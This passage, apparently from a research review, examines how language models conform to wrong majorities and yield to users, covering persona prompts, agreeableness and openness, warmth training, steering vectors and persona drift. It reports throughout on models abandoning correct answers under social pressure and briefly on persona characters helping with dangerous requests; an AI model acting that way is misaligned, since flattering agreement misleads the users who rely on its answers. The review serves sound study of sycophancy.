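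The most likely reason is that one line task was harder than the other. *LLMs Trust Their Own* drew each line as a row of equals signs, four for each unit of length, so the model had to judge which rows were equally long. When alone, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered only 70% of the items correctly, and models with 4 billion or fewer answered 48% correctly. In Bose's version, the reply that mentions a line of 15 units suggests that the prompt gave the lengths as numbers, so the model would only have had to match them.

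Counting only the items that a model first got right doesn't fully remove the problem, because some of those answers are lucky guesses. A model that drops a lucky guess when seven participants disagree hasn't abandoned a match it had identified. With three lines to choose from, a model that identified the match on 55 of 100 items and guessed on the other 45 would get about 15 of those right by chance and reach 70%. On the same assumption, more than half of the smallest models' right answers would be luck.

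Other differences may have contributed. *LLMs Trust Their Own* used seven peers instead of five and required the models to answer with a single letter, whereas at least some replies in Bose's experiment included an explanation. Its line prompt also wasn't blind in Bose's sense. The prompt called the task "a visual perception study about line length judgment", which is close to how Asch presented his experiment to participants, so a model might have recognised the experiment. Recognition can't explain the conformity on the eight other tasks, which were questions about science and logic.

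*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, from October, shows most clearly how the peers' answer matters. It tests six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model filled the gap in a sentence 100 times to show how often it used each word. The model then chose between words, first alone and then after up to ten participants had all picked the one it had used less often.

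With ten participants, the share of trials on which the models chose that word rose by 49 percentage points on average if they sometimes wrote it themselves. If they had never written it, the share rose by 30 points when the word was close in meaning to their favourite, by 24 when it shared part of the meaning, and not at all when it meant something quite different.

One sentence was about a student's feelings on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol preferred "dread". It never chose "anxiety" over "dread" when alone, but did so on 96% of trials after five participants had chosen "anxiety". It never chose "excitement", however many participants did.

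A wrong line in Bose's blind condition is like "excitement", because the model can detect that it doesn't fit. The zeros in that condition therefore show only that the models didn't accept a plainly wrong answer, not that they resist social pressure in general. It is debatable whether a switch from "dread" to "anxiety" should count as giving way, since both words fit and the other participants' choice is a reason to prefer one.

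The blind zeros are hardest to reconcile with a result from models that look at pictures. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) had models compare lines, colours and numbers of dots, choosing between two options each time. The models answered correctly when alone. After seeing wrong answers from other participants, all of them became more likely to answer wrongly, and some did so almost every time as the group grew.

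Difficulty again made a large difference. One Qwen model conformed more when the two colours were closer, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Bellina and colleagues also measured how strongly each model favoured the correct answer when alone. Across models, this confidence had no consistent relation to conformity once they took difficulty into account. So difficulty explains much of the variation in conformity, but uncertainty about the answer may not be the reason. Testing the same model on the pictures and on a written version with numerical lengths would show how much the results depend on the form of the task.

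### Imitating people without recalling an experiment

These studies rule out the narrowest form of the acting view, in which models yield only when they recognise a famous experiment. A broader form is still possible, in which models learned from people in their training text to trust friends, defer to experts and worry about standing out, without connecting these habits to any study.

Some findings fit this view well. Bellina and colleagues compared public with private answers, and most models conformed more in public, as people do, although a model has no reputation to lose. Models also yielded more to scientists and judges than to children. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, some models were assigned to an arbitrary "Group Blue". They conformed on 16.4% of trials when the wrong answers came from their own group and on 4.2% when they came from "Group Green". In 1990, Abrams and colleagues found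 a much larger gap in the same direction in people, 58% against 8%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* considers training text the most likely source of the models' preference, since models have no group to protect.

The imitation is patchy, though. Asch also found that a single ally who gives the right answer cuts conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, a result almost as well known as the experiment itself. Yet in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, average conformity barely changed when one ally was added (14.1%, compared with 13.3% without one), and five of the 12 models conformed more. The small and medium-sized models gave up the wrong answer only as the allies neared or reached a majority, so they seemed to respond to how many others gave each answer. In the picture tasks, by contrast, one correct answer in five was enough to reduce conformity markedly.

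The debates between models that Xu and colleagues ran help test how far the acting view extends to personas. Those agents had no famous experiment to recognise, yet prompts for agreeableness still changed who won, so memory of Asch can't explain the effect. Most of the effect disappeared when the prompt only named the trait and the model would have had to rely on a stereotype of agreeable people, so a stereotype doesn't seem to explain most of it either.

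Agreeableness is a poor trait for testing whether a model draws on stereotypes, because the stereotype, the usual wording of the prompts and some of the human evidence all suggest that agreeable people conform more. Neuroticism would be a better choice, because most people would probably guess that an anxious person gives in to a group, but neither Crutchfield nor Kosloff and colleagues found that neurotic people conformed more. A blind prompt could describe someone who sleeps badly, worries about money and cries easily, without mentioning other people's opinions. If that character conformed more than a calm one, the model would be following the popular idea of anxious people rather than the research findings.

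## Whether an agreeable persona changes behaviour or only self-description

Serapio-García and colleagues found that a model's questionnaire scores closely follow its trait prompt, but the prompt might change little besides those scores. If so, a researcher who used a questionnaire to check that a persona had worked would learn nothing about how readily the model yields to social pressure.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) report that an agreeable persona transforms a model's self-description but barely changes how often it gives in to a user. (This is a different Han from the one who studied refund disputes.) In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai report that most models agree with users more often the more agreeable their persona is. Both results can be true, though they seem to conflict, because the first paper compares an agreeable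 persona with no persona, while the second compares more agreeable personas with less agreeable ones.

### A large change on the questionnaire and a small one in behaviour

Han and colleagues gave personas to 12 instruction-tuned models. Six had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the six larger ones included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Llama model with 405 billion. One persona reads "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." There were nine versions, combining three phrasings of the instruction with three sets of adjectives. None tells the model to compromise or avoid arguments, though "agreeable" can itself mean willing to agree.

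In the sycophancy task, the model read a moral dilemma with no agreed answer and said yes or no. It then saw the same dilemma with a user's opinion, which always opposed its first answer. The user's only argument was "because I think this is the more ethical choice". A changed answer counted as sycophantic, so the task measured yielding directly.

The researchers then tested how well a model's responses reveal whether it had the agreeable persona or an ordinary prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change as a score rises. In the comparison they highlight, the coefficient for self-rated agreeableness is 3.95, so a rating one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the model had the persona by e^3.95, or about 52. If the odds were even, this would raise the probability from 50% to 98%. The coefficient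 for sycophancy is 0.03, so the same increase in that score would raise the probability from 50% to only 51%.

Similarly, a second persona, described with words such as "disciplined" and "persistent", changed the models' ratings of their own self-control but not how many cards they turned over in a gambling game.

The questionnaire results make the small effects on behaviour more convincing. Without them, we might suspect that the models had simply ignored the personas.

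### Why the contrast is less sharp than it looks

The questionnaire covers qualities such as kindness and cooperation, which the persona has just attributed to the model, so the model only has to restate the prompt to score high. In the dilemma task, it has to work out what an agreeable person would do when a user disagrees. A compassionate character might refuse to change its answer because it feels strongly about a moral question. We should therefore expect the questionnaire coefficient to be much larger than the dilemma coefficient, even if personas do affect behaviour.

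The effect on sycophancy wasn't always negligible either. Across the three phrasings of the persona, the coefficient ranged from -0.05 to 0.32, and the results from non-significant to significant at the 0.1% level. Ignoring the control variables, a coefficient of 0.32 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.3, which is small but doesn't fit the claim that only self-description changes.

The regression also pools all 12 models. It allows them to differ in how sycophantic they usually are, but not in how they respond to the persona, so an increase in some models could cancel a decrease in others. Something like this happened elsewhere in the study, in a test of whether self-rated agreeableness predicted sycophancy in models without a trait persona. Higher ratings went with less sycophancy in the small models (a coefficient of -10.46) and more in the large models (6.61). Both results were significant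 at the 1% level, but the coefficient for all the models together was 0.91 and not significant.

The study had no disagreeable persona. Such a persona might have changed behaviour more, but it might also have been harder to confirm with a questionnaire. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova simply told six models that they had high or low agreeableness. With the high prompt, every model rated itself at least 4.4 out of 5. With the low prompt, the ratings ranged from 1.21 for GPT-4o Mini to 3.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, which is above the midpoint. In at least 77 of 100 runs each, four of the models did not accept "Insult people" as a description of themselves.

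### A better questionnaire

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *The Personality Illusion* by the same team, tested whether the Big Five questionnaire was the reason for the weak link between self-ratings and behaviour. Eleven models filled in a questionnaire and did a task in the same conversation, so each model could see its own ratings as it acted. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing. Only 3 of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait gave a significant correlation, about as many as expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

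Questions about what the model intended to do in the task predicted its behaviour much better. For sycophancy, intentions and behaviour had a correlation of 0.47 within the same conversation. But the correlation collapsed when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. Sycophancy wasn't consistent across conversations, so there was no stable tendency for any questionnaire to predict.

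These tests provide less evidence about personas than they seem to. Most of them kept the persona constant and varied only the randomness of the output and the wording of a neutral prompt. That leaves little variation in personality, which makes any link between self-ratings and behaviour hard to detect. Kocielnik and colleagues also tested personas, which made self-ratings steadier between conversations but didn't make behaviour match those ratings.

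### Agreeableness and agreement in 275 characters

Shah and colleagues used a much wider range of characters, writing 275 short descriptions based mainly on people's work and conduct. Examples include a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse, a monk who prays for the suffering, and a private equity partner who strips the assets of struggling manufacturers. There is no mention of giving way or standing firm in the printed examples, which makes the study one of the better tests of whether a trait prompt works only as a disguised instruction.

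All 13 models were downloadable and had between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters. Each model rated every character on 40 questionnaire statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then responded as each character to 4,950 opinions on 33 topics, from diet to immigration. In one, the user argues that schools should abolish grades and asks whether that wouldn't clearly make education better. The model had to begin its reply by agreeing (scored 1), disagreeing (0), or partially agreeing or disagreeing (0.5). A character's sycophancy score is its average over all the opinions.

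The table gives these averages as percentages. The last two columns divide the characters at the median for agreeableness.

| Model | Correlation with agreeableness | No persona | All personas | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B | -0.20 | 37 | 59 | 62 | 57 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.64 | 32 | 18 | 14 | 21 |
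| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 41 | 17 | 15 | 20 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.68 | 36 | 14 | 11 | 17 |
| Yi 6B Chat | -0.29 | 51 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 46 | 29 | 25 | 33 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 40 | 32 | 30 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 36 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 48 | 41 | 39 | 42 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | -0.48 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 40 |

Nine models show a positive correlation, and in Llama 3.1 8B it reaches 0.87. Averaging over thousands of opinions removes most of the noise, so even small differences in the characters' behaviour can produce a correlation this high. The more agreeable half of Llama's characters scored 9% and the less agreeable half 1%, one of the largest gaps in the table. GPT-OSS 20B has a correlation of -0.48, but its two halves differ by only 1.5 points.

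Playing a character also made most models agree with users less. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the characters scored lower than the model did with no persona. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36% without a persona and 9% with the more agreeable characters, so giving it a typical agreeable character would make it less sycophantic than giving it none.

Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit character gives the model an anchor for its behaviour. It may also matter that a character has its own opinions, while developers train a default assistant to give answers that users like. A very kind character, such as a monk, can still reject most of what a stranger says about real estate.

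### The Trait-Truthfulness Gap

Shah and colleagues combine agreement and agreeableness in an index called the Trait-Truthfulness Gap:

TTG = (S_p - S_base) × (1 + A_p)

Here S_p is the sycophancy score with persona p, S_base is the score with no persona, and A_p is the persona's agreeableness on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages are 0.05, 0.36 and 0.46, so the index is (0.05 - 0.36) × (1 + 0.46) = -0.31 × 1.46 = -0.45. The paper gives -0.434 because it calculates the index for each persona before averaging. It labels personas with an index below -0.1 "truthful" and those with an index above 0.1 "deceptive". The truthful zone contains 99.3% of Llama's personas.

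The index obscures the relationship that the paper reports. Suppose Llama's more agreeable half has an average agreeableness of 0.62 and the other half 0.30, about what a bell-shaped distribution would give. The index is then (0.09 - 0.36) × 1.62 = -0.44 for the more agreeable half and (0.01 - 0.36) × 1.30 = -0.46 for the other. These values are almost equal, although the more agreeable half had nine times the sycophancy score.

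This happens because the second factor enlarges any change the persona causes. If a persona raises agreement, as most did in Gemma 3 1B, agreeable characters get a higher score for deception, as intended, but if it lowers agreement, they are rated more truthful just for being agreeable. Reporting the agreement scores with and without personas separately would be simpler and more informative.

The word "truthful" is also misleading. The opinions are mostly matters of judgment, and the index measures only whether the model agreed less than usual. A character that rejected every opinion, including sensible ones, would count as very truthful.

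### How far to trust the correlations

The study didn't ask for the model's opinion before giving the user's, so it measures agreement rather than yielding. The therapist would probably reject the suggestion that people who discuss their mental health at work want attention, because she cares about such people. The private equity partner might agree with a user who defends high profits simply because the partner already holds that view. Agreeable characters may therefore have agreed more often partly because they shared more of the opinions on the list. Pairing each opinion with its opposite would help to separate shared opinions from yielding, since only a yielding character should tend to agree with both.

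Each model rated the agreeableness of the characters it played. A general habit of saying yes shouldn't distort these ratings much, because half of the statements describe disagreeable qualities. But some small models could hardly tell the characters apart, which is a bigger problem. The standard deviation of the ratings was between 0.06 and 0.09 in three of the four models without a positive correlation, and at least 0.16 in eight of the nine models with a positive correlation. Yi 6B rated the characters so similarly that the median split put 258 of them in the more agreeable group and 17 in the other. The three models with the low standard deviations may have shown no positive correlation because their ratings were poor. Using one set of ratings from people or a stronger model for all 13 models would test this.

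The paper describes its scoring as keyword matching, but the program mainly checked the required opening words and searched the rest of the reply only if those were missing. This should be fairly reliable. A comparison with human judgments would be better. The paper says there is one in an appendix, but the appendix gives only the scoring rules.

The reported effect sizes are also inconsistent. The introduction gives a *d* of 2.33 for SmolLM3 3B, but the tables give 0.46, and their largest value is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. One caption lists Granite 3.3 2B among the less susceptible models, although it has the third-largest *d*. The correlations are the same throughout the paper and fit the other tables, so the general pattern is probably sound, but the 2.33 figure is best ignored.

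### How both papers can be right

If the default assistant already agrees with users about as often as a very agreeable character would, an agreeable persona should change little, while a disagreeable one should reduce agreement. Shah and colleagues' results fit this idea fairly well. For each model, they fitted a line that predicts agreement from agreeableness, which we can use to estimate how often a character with the highest possible agreeableness would agree. In six of the nine models with a positive correlation, the estimate is within about 3 percentage points of the score without a persona. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which both papers tested, the estimate is 41% and the score without a persona is 40%.

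The estimates fit the other three models less well. They are 12 points too low for Llama 3.1 8B, 8 points too high for OLMo 3 7B and 25 points too high for SmolLM3 3B. SmolLM3 rated nearly all the characters as similarly agreeable, so its estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. Even so, the small effect in *The Personality Illusion* is roughly what these lines predict.

The idea doesn't extend to bargaining, where agreeable prompts led to many more deals. To test it on sycophancy, we could add a disagreeable persona to the moral dilemma task. If the idea holds there, that persona should change its answers less often than both the agreeable persona and the default assistant.

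Task wording may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophantic agreement of 93% with casual prompts, 5% with neutral prompts and 2% with expert framing. Differences this large could easily outweigh the effect of a persona. Many of Shah and colleagues' users are chatty and open with "Honestly", whereas in the dilemma task the model must choose the most ethical decision and answer only yes or no.

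Model size is a less convincing explanation. Shah and colleagues suggest that the link with agreeableness may be weaker in larger models, but their only evidence comes from GPT-OSS 20B. The larger gpt-oss-120B followed Bose's agreeable persona almost every time. Bose's prompt gave the persona a preference for group harmony and mentioned a conformity experiment by name, while Shah and colleagues' characters had no such hints. The prompts may therefore explain the difference within this model family.

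Han and colleagues predicted the persona from the behaviour rather than the reverse, but this also matters little. If agreeable models had consistently changed their answers more often, the association would have appeared either way.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, made models warmer through training, so the models had no written instruction to follow. They rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then trained five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories that had verifiable answers.

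The warm models made about 7 percentage points more errors than the originals on the plain questions. The gap grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London". Only the extra 4 points or so are evidence of greater yielding, because the other 7 were present without any pressure. The gap also grew to about 12 points when the user expressed sadness without suggesting an answer.

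Training on warm replies, rather than training in general, seems to be responsible. Two models trained on cold versions of the same conversations did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models also kept nearly all of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, though the smallest one scored lower on one of the two tests.

Ibrahim and colleagues also put the instructions they had used to rewrite the replies into the prompts of two models that had not been trained to be warm. Errors again increased, by as much as 14 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, but less consistently than after training. Prompting a model to be warm can therefore change how accurately it answers, not only how it describes itself.

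This is the best evidence that an agreeable manner makes a model yield when nothing in the prompt asks it to. But warmth is only one part of agreeableness, and the effect may not extend beyond questions of fact. The small models that Liu, Wang and colleagues trained towards the Myers-Briggs "feeling" type became less willing to accept low offers.

### Steering a model from inside

Researchers can also apply a persona by changing a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They record the activations while the model plays a role, subtract those of the default assistant, and add the difference, called a steering vector, when the model answers new questions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* did this with roles that other researchers had recorded without sycophancy in mind. In its philosophy questions, a user stated an opinion before the model chose between two answers.

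Vectors for a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate all reduced sycophancy in both models tested. In Gemma 2 27B, the sceptic vector lowered the share of sycophantic answers by 9.6 points. Here too, the vectors for accommodating characters (a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator) didn't produce a matching increase. Qwen 3 32B may have had little room for one, since it already agreed with the user 84% of the time, but Gemma agreed only 60% of the time and had plenty of room to agree more.

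With the sceptic or judge vector, Qwen still judged all 16 factual claims correctly in a small test, half of them true and half false, so the vectors didn't turn it into a contrarian. But random vectors also reduced Qwen's sycophancy on average, so some of the effect in that model may come from disturbing it rather than from the role. The name of a role also didn't reliably predict its effect. Steering towards a scientist reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from one.

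Agreeableness may not be the trait closest to sycophancy inside a model. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared the steering vector for sycophancy with vectors for the traits of HEXACO, a six-trait personality framework related to the Big Five. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the sycophancy vector was most similar to the extraversion vector. These results are preliminary, and similar vectors don't necessarily have similar effects on behaviour.

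In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), chatbots that people rated as more sycophantic were also rated as more agreeable, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation between sycophancy and extraversion was 0.27. The sycophancy and agreeableness ratings are both impressions, and a friendly tone could raise them even if the chatbot never changed an answer.

### Personas that fade during a conversation

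Most of these experiments test a persona in a single reply or a short exchange, but a user may talk to the same character for hours. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds, then cut the conversations off at ten points and added test questions there.

As the conversations grew longer, the models' Big Five scores moved away from the characters' scores and towards those of the same model without a persona. The scores moved faster when the user asked for help with ordinary tasks than when the user interviewed the character about itself. The characters were at first more willing than the default assistant to help with dangerous requests, but this difference also shrank over time.

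Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't test sycophancy, but if it follows the same pattern, Llama 3.1 8B should start near the 5% agreement it showed with a persona and climb towards the 36% it showed without one. A company that relied on a sceptical character to prevent sycophancy would then lose much of the benefit in long conversations. An agreeable character might seem to last better, but only because it started closer to the model's default behaviour.

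Other work suggests that fading can begin early and is hard to prevent. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds. The paper also suggests that sycophancy may worsen drift, since training rewards models for socially desirable responses. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues had pairs of models discuss 36 personal topics. Larger models drifted more, and assigning a persona didn't reliably help. Personas may be especially hard to maintain in debates. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which instructions that encouraged debate made agents' personas less stable. Xu and colleagues' debates lasted only four rounds, so a stubborn agent might not stay stubborn in a longer one.

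The default assistant character can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far models' activations moved from that character over conversations of up to 15 turns. They moved only slightly in conversations about coding and writing, but much further when users worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. So if a persona fades during an emotional conversation, the model may not return to its usual assistant character. To test this, a study would need to ask the same sycophancy questions at several points in both practical and emotional conversations, with an agreeable persona, a disagreeable persona and no persona.

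## Whether openness makes a model yield more or less

Openness was the only Big Five trait that predicted conformity in Franzen and Mader's experiment, and more open people conformed less. Prompting models to be open-minded seems to have the opposite effect. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) found that three models changed their position more often the more open-minded the prompt told them to be. One likely reason for the difference is that "open" refers to a personality trait in the experiment and to open-mindedness in the prompts.

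### Independence and readiness to revise

An open person may be independent of convention. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) describes open people as often thinking and acting in "individualistic and nonconforming ways". But an open person may also be ready to revise a belief when someone offers a reason. Descriptions of the trait often include both tendencies. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), for example, calls open people receptive to new ideas and cites research that links openness to less reliance on established norms.

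Someone can be unconventional without being willing to change their mind, and the reverse is also possible. A very conventional accountant, for example, may correct herself as soon as someone points out a mistake.

Independent people should be less likely to follow a wrong majority, as Eck and Gebauer argue, but they have no special reason to reject a good argument. People who readily revise their beliefs should accept good arguments more often. Their response to a majority that gives no reasons should depend on the question. Five people who misjudge an obvious line provide little evidence about its length, but if five people agree on a hard question, that might be some evidence for their answer.

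Responses to bad arguments help distinguish readiness to revise one's beliefs from suggestibility, a tendency to go along with whatever others say. Bilgin and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking judged arguments more accurately, whatever they already believed. They should reject most bad arguments, whereas suggestible people would accept many. The table compares having each quality with lacking it.

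| Quality | Wrong majority, no reasons given | Good argument | Bad argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from convention | Yields less | Little difference | Little difference |
| Readiness to revise a belief | Depends on how hard the question is | Yields more | Little difference, or yields less |
| Suggestibility | Yields more | Yields more | Yields more |

### Belief boxes and five levels of open-mindedness

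Bilgin and colleagues gave each agent a "belief box", a list in its prompt of statements the agent is supposed to believe. Each belief has a strength from 1 to 5. They instructed agents to express beliefs of strength 1 tentatively and to defend beliefs of strength 5 firmly and passionately. The prompt also sets one of five levels of open-mindedness.

They describe how an argument should change a belief with a simple equation:

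new strength = old strength + λ × a

Here a is the force and direction of the argument, and λ is the agent's open-mindedness, from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent holds a belief at strength 5 and hears an argument against it with a force of -3. If λ is 0.2, the new strength is 5 - 0.6 = 4.4, and if λ is 0.8, it is 5 - 2.4 = 2.6. Since λ multiplies the force of every argument, a higher value makes the agent easier to move, but no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The researchers asked the models for their new position and treated the answer as the result of the equation, although the agents didn't calculate it.

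The levels describe something closer to suggestibility than to either sense of openness. The level 1 prompt includes the words "dismiss opposing arguments without consideration and don't change your stance". Levels 2 and 3 are nearly identical, and both require a strong opposing argument. At level 4, any opposing argument is enough. Level 5 reads "You accept an opposing argument and change your stance", which states the outcome as directly as any of the agreeableness prompts.

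The first experiment used 46 cases from professional ethics. In one, the question is whether an insurance agent who sells a policy breaks a rule against misconduct in bad faith. Each case came from a debating game in which a judge had chosen the more convincing of two arguments. The model received one argument as its own, read the other, and then answered with a single yes or no whether it changed its stance.

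All three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini) changed their stance more often at higher levels of open-mindedness. GPT-4o-mini changed least often, especially at the first two levels, and Phi-4 changed most often at the last two. Switches became more common both from the losing argument to the winning one and in the other direction. If the prompt had only made the models more responsive to good reasons, they would probably not have abandoned the winning argument more often.

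The models also filled in the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire whose items on open-mindedness cover curiosity, art and imagination. The level 1 prompt mentioned none of these, but Phi-4 still rated itself 3 out of 100, perhaps because the prompt labelled its open-mindedness "very low". Llama 3.3's rating rose from 30 at level 1 to 77 at level 3, then fell to 71 at level 5. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 8 to 57, then fell to 53. So raising the level above 3 made these two models more willing to change their stance, but they didn't describe themselves as more curious or imaginative.

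In a second experiment, a closed-minded agent tried to talk an open-minded one out of a belief over four rounds. In all three models, the persuader was more effective when its belief box held the position it was arguing for at strength 5 rather than strength 1. Persuaders that strongly believed the opposite did worse than those that believed it weakly, except in Phi-4.

### What happened under peer pressure

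In the third experiment, one agent with the right answer, or the winning side of an ethics case, debated one or more peers who all held the same opposing view. The debates covered the ethics cases and 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The table shows the percentage of debates in which the agent abandoned its initial belief.

| Model | MMLU, 1 peer | MMLU, 3 peers | Ethics, 1 peer | Ethics, 2 peers | Ethics, 3 peers | Ethics, 4 peers |
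|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| Phi-4 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 35.2 | 31.3 | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Bilgin and colleagues conclude that larger groups have more influence, but only Phi-4's results on the ethics cases clearly support this. On MMLU, all three models yielded less often to three peers than to one, and on the ethics cases Llama 3.3 yielded about half as often to four peers as to one. GPT-4o-mini's 0.8% represents only about two debates.

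The prompts may explain the weak effect of group size. Every agent, including the peers, was at level 5 and was instructed to accept opposing arguments, so the peers may not have held the majority position very firmly. Every agent also began with a belief of strength 5, which came with an instruction to defend it firmly. These instructions conflict, so the rates may mostly reflect which one each model gave more weight.

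The experiment can't show how openness affects conformity, because it had no closed-minded agents for comparison. It does show that a model often keeps its stance even when told to change it. Llama 3.3 kept its belief in more than 80% of debates in every condition.

### Open and closed characters in moral debates

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt closer to the Big Five trait. Its open character has a vivid imagination, a passion for the arts and a strong sense of adventure, and the description doesn't mention changing one's mind. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played 500 characters. Each character had one Big Five trait set to high or low and the other four set to neutral, and the characters also differed in age, gender, country, class and politics.

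The characters judged 131 quarrels from a Reddit forum, all of which had divided human readers evenly, by rating who was more to blame on a five-point scale. Two characters who disagreed then debated for up to five rounds, rating the quarrel again in each round and stopping early if their ratings matched. The prompt allowed them to keep or change their rating and included the statement that "intellectual honesty matters more than consistency".

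Liu and colleagues report that debates involving open characters ended in agreement more often than those involving closed ones. This alone doesn't show who gave way, since the open character might have persuaded the other. But when a debate did end in agreement, closed characters were more likely to have kept their original rating. Together, these results suggest that closed characters yielded less, because they changed their rating to reach agreement in a smaller share of all their debates.

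This is the best evidence that a description of openness, rather than an order to change one's mind, makes a model yield more, but it has two weaknesses. The closed character's description includes "You don't like to be challenged", which is close to an instruction to resist. The descriptions also call the open character's views liberal and the closed character's conservative. Since characters with libertarian politics reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, some of the effect may come from politics rather than openness.

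The closed characters may also have resisted pressure because they were more certain to begin with. The probability that a model assigned to its first rating averaged about 83% for closed characters, the highest of the ten personality profiles, and about 76% for open ones. But initial certainty can't explain resistance in general, because disagreeable characters began with the lowest probability, about 70%, and also tended to keep their ratings.

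### Agents that describe themselves as easily swayed

In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) created agents from demographic details, such as being a woman in her thirties from the rural South, but didn't assign openness. They sometimes added an opinion or a detail that implied one. They then asked each agent about itself and checked whether it behaved accordingly in conversation.

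Each agent first rated a statement from 1 to 5. The nine statements ranged from "Taxes help to meet the needs of society" to "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi". The agent then answered nine yes-or-no questions, and the number of yes answers was its openness score. The researchers paired agents with different combinations of preference and openness, and each pair discussed the statement for up to five turns per agent. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated their agreement from 1 to 5 after every turn, and the researchers used the final rating as the result.

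Pairs with higher combined openness agreed more in seven of the nine models, which had between 0.6 and 12 billion parameters. But the openness score comes from questions about whether the agent is a people pleaser, feels pressure to conform to group norms, or second-guesses its choices after hearing someone else's opinion. Someone who is open in the sense of being independent would answer no. The result therefore means that agents that describe themselves as easily swayed tend to agree more, which is a reasonable check on self-description but weak evidence about the Big Five trait.

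Two of the questions ask whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing and whether it stands firm on well-researched decisions. A yes to either adds to the score, even though it would suggest that the agent resists pressure. An agent can reach the maximum of 9 only by claiming both to adapt to the majority and to stand firm.

A habit of saying yes might also produce some of the correlation. An agent with this habit would get a high openness score and would tend to endorse the statement under discussion. Pairs who both strongly endorsed the statement received the highest agreement ratings. Pairing agents with many different profiles should reduce this problem, but Mooney and colleagues don't adjust the correlation for the agents' preferences. They report that it is positive and statistically significant, but not how large it is.

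### Whether the agents acted in line with their profiles

Mooney and colleagues argue that their agents are consistent only on the surface. In Gemma 3 12B, the model they examined most closely, average agreement fell, as expected, from 3.76 when two agents had the same preference to 1.90 when their preferences were as far apart as possible. But among the pairs with opposite preferences, those with the lowest openness agreed most, although we would expect them to agree least.

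Only one of the nine models passed this test. The test required the least open pairs to agree significantly less than every other group, so a model could fail it without showing Gemma's reversal. The flawed openness score may also have contributed to the failures. An agent that answers no to every question scores 0 and counts as least open, even though it has said that it doesn't stand firm.

Other tests produced similar failures. Telling both agents to take a strong stance should have driven opponents further apart, but in Gemma it raised their agreement by 0.20. Pairs who both strongly disliked something averaged a rating of 2.6, compared with 4.8 for pairs who both strongly liked it.

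Judging errors may explain part of the gap between shared likes and shared dislikes. In one printed conversation, both agents prefer autumn to spring: one says "Fall's the best" and the other complains that spring is muddy. Yet the judge gave them 2 out of 5 after every turn. It gave two opponents of immigration a final rating of 1. At least in these cases, the judge seems to have scored rejection of the statement as disagreement between the speakers. Some of what Mooney and colleagues count as incoherence in the agents is therefore probably measurement error.

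Even an accurate agreement rating wouldn't show who yielded. In another conversation, two agents with openness scores of 9 discussed whether beaches are better than mountains. When asked alone, the first had strongly agreed that they are. After the second said it preferred mountains, the first replied that it liked both, "but the mountains are where I'm from". It may have yielded immediately, or it may never have had a stable preference for beaches. Asking each agent several times before the conversation, and again alone afterwards, would help distinguish these two explanations.

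### Neuroticism and conscientiousness

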